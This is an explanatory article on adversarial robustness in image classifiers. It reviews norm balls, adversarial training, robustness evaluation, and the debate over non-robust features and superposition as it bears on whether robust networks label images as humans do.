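# Does robustness to norm-bounded perturbations show that a classifier has learned to label as humans do?

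## What norm-bounded robustness measures and what it is asked to stand for

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers usually build one by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of training images. Its test accuracy is the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly. Robustness researchers often call this "clean accuracy" because the images are unaltered. The labels ultimately come from people, so test accuracy already measures agreement with people, but only on one collection of ordinary pictures. Most of the research uses MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

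A classifier can score well on such a test and still fail on pictures that look identical to the ones it got right. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. According to the caption of a reprint in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, the network's output went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. No pixel value changed by more than .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People see the same panda in the original and in the altered picture, which is called an adversarial example.

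The pattern was not random noise. Training uses a cost J that is high when the output is wrong, and the gradient of J with respect to the input x shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would push the cost up. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. One such step is often enough because an image has so many values. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, and that product grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a much smaller problem, telling handwritten 3s from 7s with a linear classifier, a step of ε = .25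 took the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and people can still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues took findings of this kind to suggest that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". Much of the wider interest in robustness rests on that idea. If every classifier with the right concepts would be robust, then a fragile classifier lacks them, but a robust one may lack them too. Whether robustness is still good evidence that a classifier has the right concepts depends on what exactly researchers measure under that name.

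### Norms and norm balls

To claim that a classifier withstands small changes, one needs a measure of size. Write the change as a vector δ with one entry per pixel value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the measures in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

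Setting p to 1 or 2 gives two of the usual norms, and the extreme cases, 0 and ∞, have simple interpretations.

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ at all, however much they differ.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value, with no limit on how many values change.

Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under all four norms, but the size of a change spread over the whole image differs greatly from one norm to another.

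The norm ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. For ℓ∞ the "ball" is really a cube, since every value may move by up to ε in either direction independently of the rest. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Per pixel that is very little. The corners of the cube, though, lie much farther from its centre than the faces do. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, set out how the norms bound one another, and their inequalities imply

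$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

where d is the number of values in the image. The right-hand side becomes an equality when every value moves by the full amount, which is to say at a corner. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, whose square root is about 55.4, so the farthest corner lies at an ℓ2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. On ImageNet the usual radius is 4/255. At 224 × 224 pixels the square root of d is about 388, and the farthest corner lies at 388 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1. The allowance per pixel has halved and the reach has grown three and a half times. Nor are the corners out-of-the-way places: the one-step attack on the panda lands on one, except where a pixel is already too close to black or white to move the full distance.

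Researchers who use the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 usually set the radius at 0.5. That ball stops well short of the ℓ∞ cube's corners but extends beyond the cube in other directions, because it lets a single value change by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the norm and the radius.

Few researchers in this literature treat a norm as a model of human vision. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity. Göpfert and colleagues point out that how easily people notice a change depends on the image it is added to, whereas a norm gives the change the same size whatever the image.

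### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

A classifier f is robust at a test image x with label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball around x. Exact robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. Each ball includes the image itself, so this share cannot exceed test accuracy, and increasing the radius cannot raise it.

Conventional training gives almost no robustness at the usual radii. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% test accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the cost on ordinary images and the cost on images that their one-step attack had altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to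 Adversarial Attacks*, recast the idea as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches the allowed set S for the perturbation δ that makes the loss L largest. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that worst loss, averaged over the data distribution D. The label y stays fixed whatever δ does to the picture, so the objective rewards only the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

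For a network of any size nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the one-step attack:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball: return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the limit, and keep all values between black and white.
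5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

With Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

and the network then trains on the final image with the original label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels with ε = 8. Seven steps can carry a value 14 levels, nearly the full 16-level width of the cube, so the search can cross most of the ball from wherever it starts. The finished network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under the one-step attack it got 56.1% right, under seven steps of projected gradient descent 50.0%, and under twenty steps 45.8%.

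The training recipe has changed surprisingly little. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps of size 2/255 and 300 million synthetic images. Its best network ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Only the attack changed between Mądry and colleagues' 56.1% and their 45.8%. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because it finds a point in the ball that the network misclassifies. An attack can fail even when such a point exists, so the share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy. Published robust accuracies are nearly always upper bounds of this kind, because computing the exact value for these norms is NP-hard even for networks with a single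 layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard.

Searches for adversarial examples can fail for mundane reasons. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, since the highest score is still the highest. But the probability of the top class now rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the gradient had rounded to zero this way. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again. They also blame the attack's fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others.

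Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, and one of them uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so it is useful against defences that hide their gradients. Each attack runs only on images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. They retested more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the published figure. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every successful perturbation.

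The leaderboard applies AutoAttack to every entry at a fixed radius. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at run time, because such features tend to defeat standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on it, none newer than 2024, and averaged their scores. (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.)

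| Dataset and norm ball | Models | Mean test accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

These figures can still fall under stronger attacks. On RobustBench, one network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that network. Another fell from a published 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack, then to 7.40% when the maintainers ran Square Attack with more restarts. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

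A certificate is a proof that no point in the ball changes the network's answer, so the share of test images with a correct certified answer is a lower bound on the exact robust accuracy. One small network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the exact value lies between the two. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues say that provable bounds often fall far below the real robustness of networks that weren't trained for certification, which is why the leaderboard reports accuracy under attack. Proof software can also be wrong, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers. Even a flawless certificate guarantees only the network's output and gives no information about what people see in the ball.

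### From the score to human labels

People in this debate use "generalisation" for at least three different things, including accuracy on fresh data from the same source (the ordinary test score) and accuracy on shifted data, meaning images collected differently, taken from another source or degraded. Croce and colleagues test CIFAR-10 networks on shifted data using CIFAR-10.1 (a new sample), CINIC-10 (images from a different source) and CIFAR-10-C (common corruptions).

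In the most demanding sense, a classifier labels as humans do if it agrees with the human label on every input that people can label. The human label is the class that most people assign to the input, or "no class" if they see none. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, take this agreement as the goal of robust classification, including on rare inputs, inputs from outside the data distribution and adversarial examples. A network with 100% test accuracy could still be far from this goal.

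Let h(x) be the human label, and take a test image x where h(x) = y. Robustness at x requires f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball, while agreement with people requires f(x′) = h(x′) for every x′ in the ball. If h(x′) = y everywhere in the ball, the two requirements are identical, and a perfect robustness score would mean perfect agreement with people inside the balls. If people give even one x′ in the ball another label, no classifier can meet both requirements, because a classifier that labels x′ as people do fails the robustness test.

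So the score depends on an assumption about human vision. Croce and colleagues say they rely on radii chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" inside the ball. No attack on a network can test that assumption, and Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 "horse" for which it fails at a radius of 8/255.

Robust accuracy places no constraint on how a classifier labels images outside the balls. Two classifiers could agree throughout every ball around the test images, disagree on every other image, and still have the same robust accuracy. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is enough to move it outside its ball, because some pixel values along sharp edges change by much more than 8/255.

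Inside the ball, a classifier can disagree with people in two ways. It makes a sensitivity error when its answer changes although the human label has not, as with the panda. It makes an invariance error when it keeps its answer although the human label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues count only changes to another class, and leave out images in which people no longer see any class. Robust accuracy penalises sensitivity errors but not invariance errors. It even records a failure when the human label changes inside the ball and the classifier correctly changes its answer to match. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class for every input never makes a sensitivity error. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse in this way when they trained them against a strong attack. Test accuracy would expose that collapse, but not a network that ignores meaningful changes only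 near each test image.

Researchers take three positions, depending on how much weight they give these gaps. Some hold that a classifier can resist every small perturbation only by giving up patterns that people do not use, so robustness brings its labels closer to human ones both inside and outside the balls. Others, including Tramèr and colleagues, hold that distance in pixel values does not match how different images look to people, so training for robustness in a norm ball can teach a classifier to ignore changes that matter. A third group accepts that the robustness is real but holds that the balls cover too little of the input space for success inside them to show much about how a classifier labels everything else.

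## The case that robustness moves a model toward human labels

People still see a panda in the photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues altered, so a classifier that labels pictures as people do must also label it "panda". Wherever people would give the same label to every image in a norm ball, a classifier must be robust in that ball to agree with them. A network that lacks this robustness has not learned to label as people do, even if its test accuracy is high.

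A classifier can pass a robustness test without labeling as humans do, so anyone who reads robustness as progress toward human labels needs a reason to think that real networks pass by becoming more like people. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) look for that reason in adversarial training, which they describe as a "prior", meaning a preference that engineers impose in advance about what the network should learn. If the engineers choose perturbations that people ignore, the trained network shares more of people's invariances, which should make it more likely to use features like theirs. Convolutional layers are an earlier example from computer vision, introduced to make networks insensitive to where an object appears in the picture.

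Proponents of this view don't claim that norm balls contain every change that people ignore. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) "fully agree" that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small subset of those that models should withstand. The case therefore requires that learning to ignore this small set also changes which evidence a network uses on pictures in general. Much of the support for that claim comes from an overlapping group of researchers at MIT, and it starts with their account of the evidence that ordinary networks use.

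### Useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry a picture looks could be one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it correlates with the label:

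$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second condition for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

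A simple example shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose f measures an image's position along one fixed direction in pixel space. Let m be how far the average image lies on its own class's side of zero, and let s be the standard deviation of f. The usefulness of f is m/s. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can move any image ε toward the wrong side, so the robust usefulness is (m − ε)/s, which is positive only if m exceeds ε. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.11, the feature has a usefulness of 0.91 and separates the classes almost perfectly, but a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers its robust usefulness to about −3.6. A feature that separates the classes much less cleanly would still have positive robust usefulness if its m were above 0.5.

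Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features, with the sign of the sum as its answer. Conventional training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. In adversarial training, an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature. Putting weight on that feature then increases the loss, so the network does better without it.

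### Rebuilding the training data

To find out whether real image sets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. The first was meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. They adversarially trained a network against ℓ2 perturbations of size at most 0.5, and let g(x) stand for the activations of its penultimate layer, from which the last layer computes the class. For each training image x, they did the following:

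1. Pick another training image at random as a starting point, without regard to its class.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
3. Put the result into the new dataset with the label of x.

Because the starting image is unrelated to the label, whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. They then trained a new network on this "robust" dataset conventionally, with no attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a conventionally trained network as g.

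| How the CIFAR-10 network was trained | Unaltered test images | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Conventionally, on the "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Conventionally, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at radius 0.25 from 4.49% to about 48%. The result held even when the second network had a different architecture from the first. Adversarial training still achieves a good deal higher robust accuracy, and at radius 0.5 its accuracy is more than three times as high.

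Ilyas and colleagues also built two relabelled datasets. They perturbed every training image within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 to push a conventionally trained network toward a chosen wrong class, then gave the altered image that class as its label. In one dataset they chose the class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog", and to a person the images all look mislabelled.

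A network that learned only what people can see in this training set would call an ordinary cat a deer, and would get every ordinary test image wrong. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on it got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%, and only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels. A network trained on the randomly relabelled version got 63.3% right. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with the shifted labels and 87.9% with the random ones. The faint perturbations carried enough real information about deer for the network to recognise unaltered deer it had never seen.

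They also rebuilt the shifted dataset using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. This time the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content of the pictures. Small perturbations aimed at a robust network evidently carry few such hidden cues.

An ordinary test score may therefore depend partly on patterns that people do not use. Test images come from the same source as training images and contain the same faint patterns, so using them raises a network's score. This also explains why an attack on one network so often works on another, since networks trained on similar data tend to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

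Norm-bounded training removes non-robust features. The features people use must be among those that remain, since the perturbations don't fool people, but many other features remain too. Engstrom and colleagues mention a model that labels green pictures "frog" because frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds. A green background easily survives a perturbation of 8/255. So do overly robust features, which persist even when the perturbation is large enough to change the human label. Removing non-robust features therefore limits what the network can use, but doesn't guarantee that it uses the same features as people.

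People can apparently pick up some of what sways a classifier without using it to decide their own label for an image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that non-robust features are real predictive patterns and suggests that people may miss them because human perception isn't sharp enough. But it also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and their guesses were well above chance on most of the images.

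### Gradients and reconstructed images

If robust networks use more of the features humans use, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input should show it. Displayed as a picture, this gradient is mostly noise for conventional networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that for adversarially trained networks it tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object. They concluded that robust representations align better with human perception, and later authors call the effect "perceptually aligned gradients". The networks were not trained to produce such pictures, so the finding is an independent sign that they use more human features. Changing an image far enough along these gradients can even change the class that people see in it.

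Ilyas and colleagues later offered a mathematical explanation, and it makes the sign harder to interpret. They assume that each class is a Gaussian cloud, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The best classifier then takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so it weights each measurement by its class mean divided by its variance. Under an ℓ2 attacker with a small enough budget, and after a slight relaxation of the problem, training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

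$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. The larger it gets, the more the learned covariance looks like a multiple of the identity matrix I, which treats all directions alike.

Suppose a linear classifier uses two measurements. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is the better predictor because its means lie two standard deviations from zero, but a perturbation of 0.2 can move either mean to zero. Conventional training gives the two measurements weights of 1 and 20. For robust training with 1/λ = 0.1, the formula gives weights of 0.84 and 1.46. A linear classifier's gradient points along its weights, so the angle between the gradient and the line joining the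 class means falls from about 76° to 49°.

In this model, the gradient turns toward the difference between the classes because the attacker measures distance with the ℓ2 norm, which makes the classifier rely more on differences that are large in pixel terms. The model does not include human perception. But people often notice large pixel differences too, which may be why the gradients of robust image networks look like objects. The gradients are therefore decent evidence that a robust network responds to things people can see, but weaker evidence that it places the boundary between two classes where people do.

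Engstrom and colleagues used a different probe. They took R(x), the penultimate-layer representation of an image, and asked what other images share it. Given a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, they searched for

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

For a conventional ResNet-50, it is easy to find a barely visible change to a source image that makes its representation almost identical to that of a target image that looks nothing like it. On a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks, the same search turned the source into something that resembled the target. This happened from different starting images and from random noise.

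Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could travel to test whether local robustness alone produces this result, since a robust network's representation should hardly move under small changes. They could not match the target's representation closely until the limit was much larger than the radius used in training, though some visible traits of the target appeared in the image even under tight limits. The reconstructions also worked for targets outside the training data, including pictures from classes the network had never seen and structured random patterns. If this reading is right, training against small perturbations has reorganised the representation far beyond the training radius, as the case for robustness requires.

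Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to maximise a single component of R, without adding any constraint on what an image should look like. With robust networks, the same component brought out the same recognisable trait, such as stripes or red limbs, from any starting image. With conventional networks, the results mostly looked meaningless. Researchers had already obtained clearer pictures from conventional networks by adding such constraints, but it is hard to know how much of each picture comes from the constraint.

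However, readers have to judge these pictures by eye, and the experiments do not compare a network's labels with people's. Reconstruction shows that a robust representation retains much of what people can see in a picture, but a classifier could retain all of that and still base its label on the green background.

### Bugs, leaks and shortcuts

The feature account soon met objections, several of them in an exchange that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the result from the randomly relabelled data. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes each picture toward its assigned class can nudge the feature slightly in that direction, and a network may learn from the nudge. The accuracy would then come from slight changes in a feature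 that people can see. Goh traced at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such leaks. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the shifted version guards against them, because its robust features point firmly to the wrong class and a small nudge can't reverse them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an adversarial example need not contain any useful feature. The usual attack moves toward the target class, so it may pick up real traits of that class on the way. Turning a dog into a plane, for instance, might make the picture bluer, because planes tend to appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran used ten additional networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, and minimised

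$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

This attack is meant to find a perturbation that fools the network f while the other networks, fᵢ, still give the correct label y. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In the table, "Transfer" is the share of attacks that also made a newly trained network predict the target class.

| Perturbations | Transfer | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
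|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual attack, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled their intended network about 99% of the time, but a new network trained on the attacked images learned nothing useful from the attacks and instead learned the shifted labels from the images' visible content. The usual attack reproduced the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found, in a weaker form. Under ℓ∞ attacks, visible content had more influence than the hidden cues, so the preference for non-robust features in the original experiment is not universal.

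Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, coded as −1 or +1, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility in this case came from memorising the wrong labels.

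Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote, which cites Nakkiran's construction, that adversarial examples can have other causes, and in the *Distill* exchange they said they had never meant to claim otherwise. Their thesis is that fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features exist. This reply defends the thesis, but the possibility of other causes weakens the argument from robustness to human labels. If a network can gain robustness merely by no longer memorising noise, then higher robust accuracy alone does not show that it has replaced inhuman evidence with the kind people use. Its labels do get closer to people's inside the perturbation balls. Whether they get closer elsewhere depends on which cause of fragility the training removed, and robust accuracy does not identify that cause.

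Nakkiran also calls the definition of a useful, non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write down a second function that agrees with it on all the data but changes sharply a small distance away. This function meets the definition, so every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that the definition also covers a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one. They answer that their experiments rule this out, because in the shifted dataset an attack would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would then point to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary images. Their answer seems right, and it means the relabelling result is better evidence than the theory around it.

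Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested whether features were "useful" only for networks that learn from labels. Networks can also learn from unlabelled pictures, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. Li and colleagues argue that a feature that carries real information about the picture, as the features people use do, should help under all of these methods. They built robust and non-robust datasets using the original procedure, trained networks in each way, and fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They expressed every accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 under their worst method and the non-robust features 0.307.

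Attacks likewise transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Non-robust features taken from the other methods transferred no better. Features from a network trained by matching altered copies gave a second network 60.02% accuracy when it was trained the same way, and 18.71% when it was trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one training method.

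Half of the paper by Li and colleagues supports this case, although the paper reads as an attack on Ilyas and colleagues. It distinguishes more sharply between the features that adversarial training keeps and those it discards, and places the meaningful ones among those it keeps. But a feature's usefulness across training methods is only a proxy for whether people use it, and Li and colleagues did not test people.

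Li and colleagues also tested the "robust" dataset. A network trained on their version of it had 18.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported at that radius. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, a network trained on the same data had 12.37%. Li and colleagues made another version of the dataset from an ℓ∞-robust network. Networks trained on that version had only 3.52% robust accuracy at the same ℓ∞ radius when they learned from labels, and 0.23% under the worst of the methods without labels. Training details also mattered, since removing the usual random flips and crops lowered the ℓ2 figure from 19.49% to 8.24%. So most of an adversarially trained network's robustness does not carry over to the images made from it. Some of it must lie in how the network processes features rather than in which features the data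 contain.

### Superposition

A newer explanation starts from how networks represent features internally. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most pictures, a network can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

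On ordinary pictures, few features are active at once, so the interference between them stays small. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. Random directions in a 20-dimensional space overlap by a little under 0.2 on average, so nudging 99 other features by 0.05 each, up or down as needed, raises the reading of a target feature by about 0.9, almost as much as if it were fully present.

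Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. The networks represent more features when each feature is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying rarity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features pair off in opposite directions. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Superposition fell, and the average interference in the non-robust example they examined was twice that in the robust one.

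In real networks, nobody can control superposition this way or measure it directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, which should be harder when superposition is dense. Across four ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than clean images did, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage under projected gradient descent. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they show only that robustness is associated with a sign of lower superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of real networks' vulnerability is caused by superposition, though they take seriously the possibility that it is the main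 cause.

If superposition were the cause of adversarial vulnerability, the argument about human labels would have to change. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the relabelled-data result activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right, which explains the result without patterns in the images that people don't use. A conventional network might then already use much the same evidence as people, but represent it with too much overlap between features. Adversarial training would reduce the overlap and make the network's neurons easier to interpret, as the images from robust networks suggest, without changing which evidence the network uses.

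Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the hypothesis predict particular attacks. They built a synthetic task in which each input carries evidence for several classes and the true class is the one with the most, so that they could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. A network with a linear bottleneck must store more classes than it has dimensions. In this setting the best ℓ2 perturbation for moving the answer from class j to class k is

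$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where W_e maps inputs into the bottleneck and the vectors w are the directions from which the network reads each class. The attacks that projected gradient descent found matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give 0. When they widened the bottleneck to one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer had changed the correct answer too.

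Correlations in the data also affected how the networks packed the classes. When inputs were uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starts, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed transfer to shared features in the data, and this result provides a possible mechanism.

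In image classifiers, how well interference between classes predicts the effects of an attack depends on how narrow a bottleneck the network has. Stevinson and colleagues inserted bottlenecks before the last layer of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect that interference predicts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network. Heavy weight decay, a common way to keep a network's parameters small, produced correlations of up to 0.79 even without a bottleneck. Still, interference between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on a network with ample room to represent the classes separately.

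Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is a sufficient cause of vulnerability, not a necessary one, and they describe their account as "complementing rather than replacing" earlier ones. It does amend one part of the feature account, in which Ilyas and colleagues define robustness as a property of a feature and the data. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the class.

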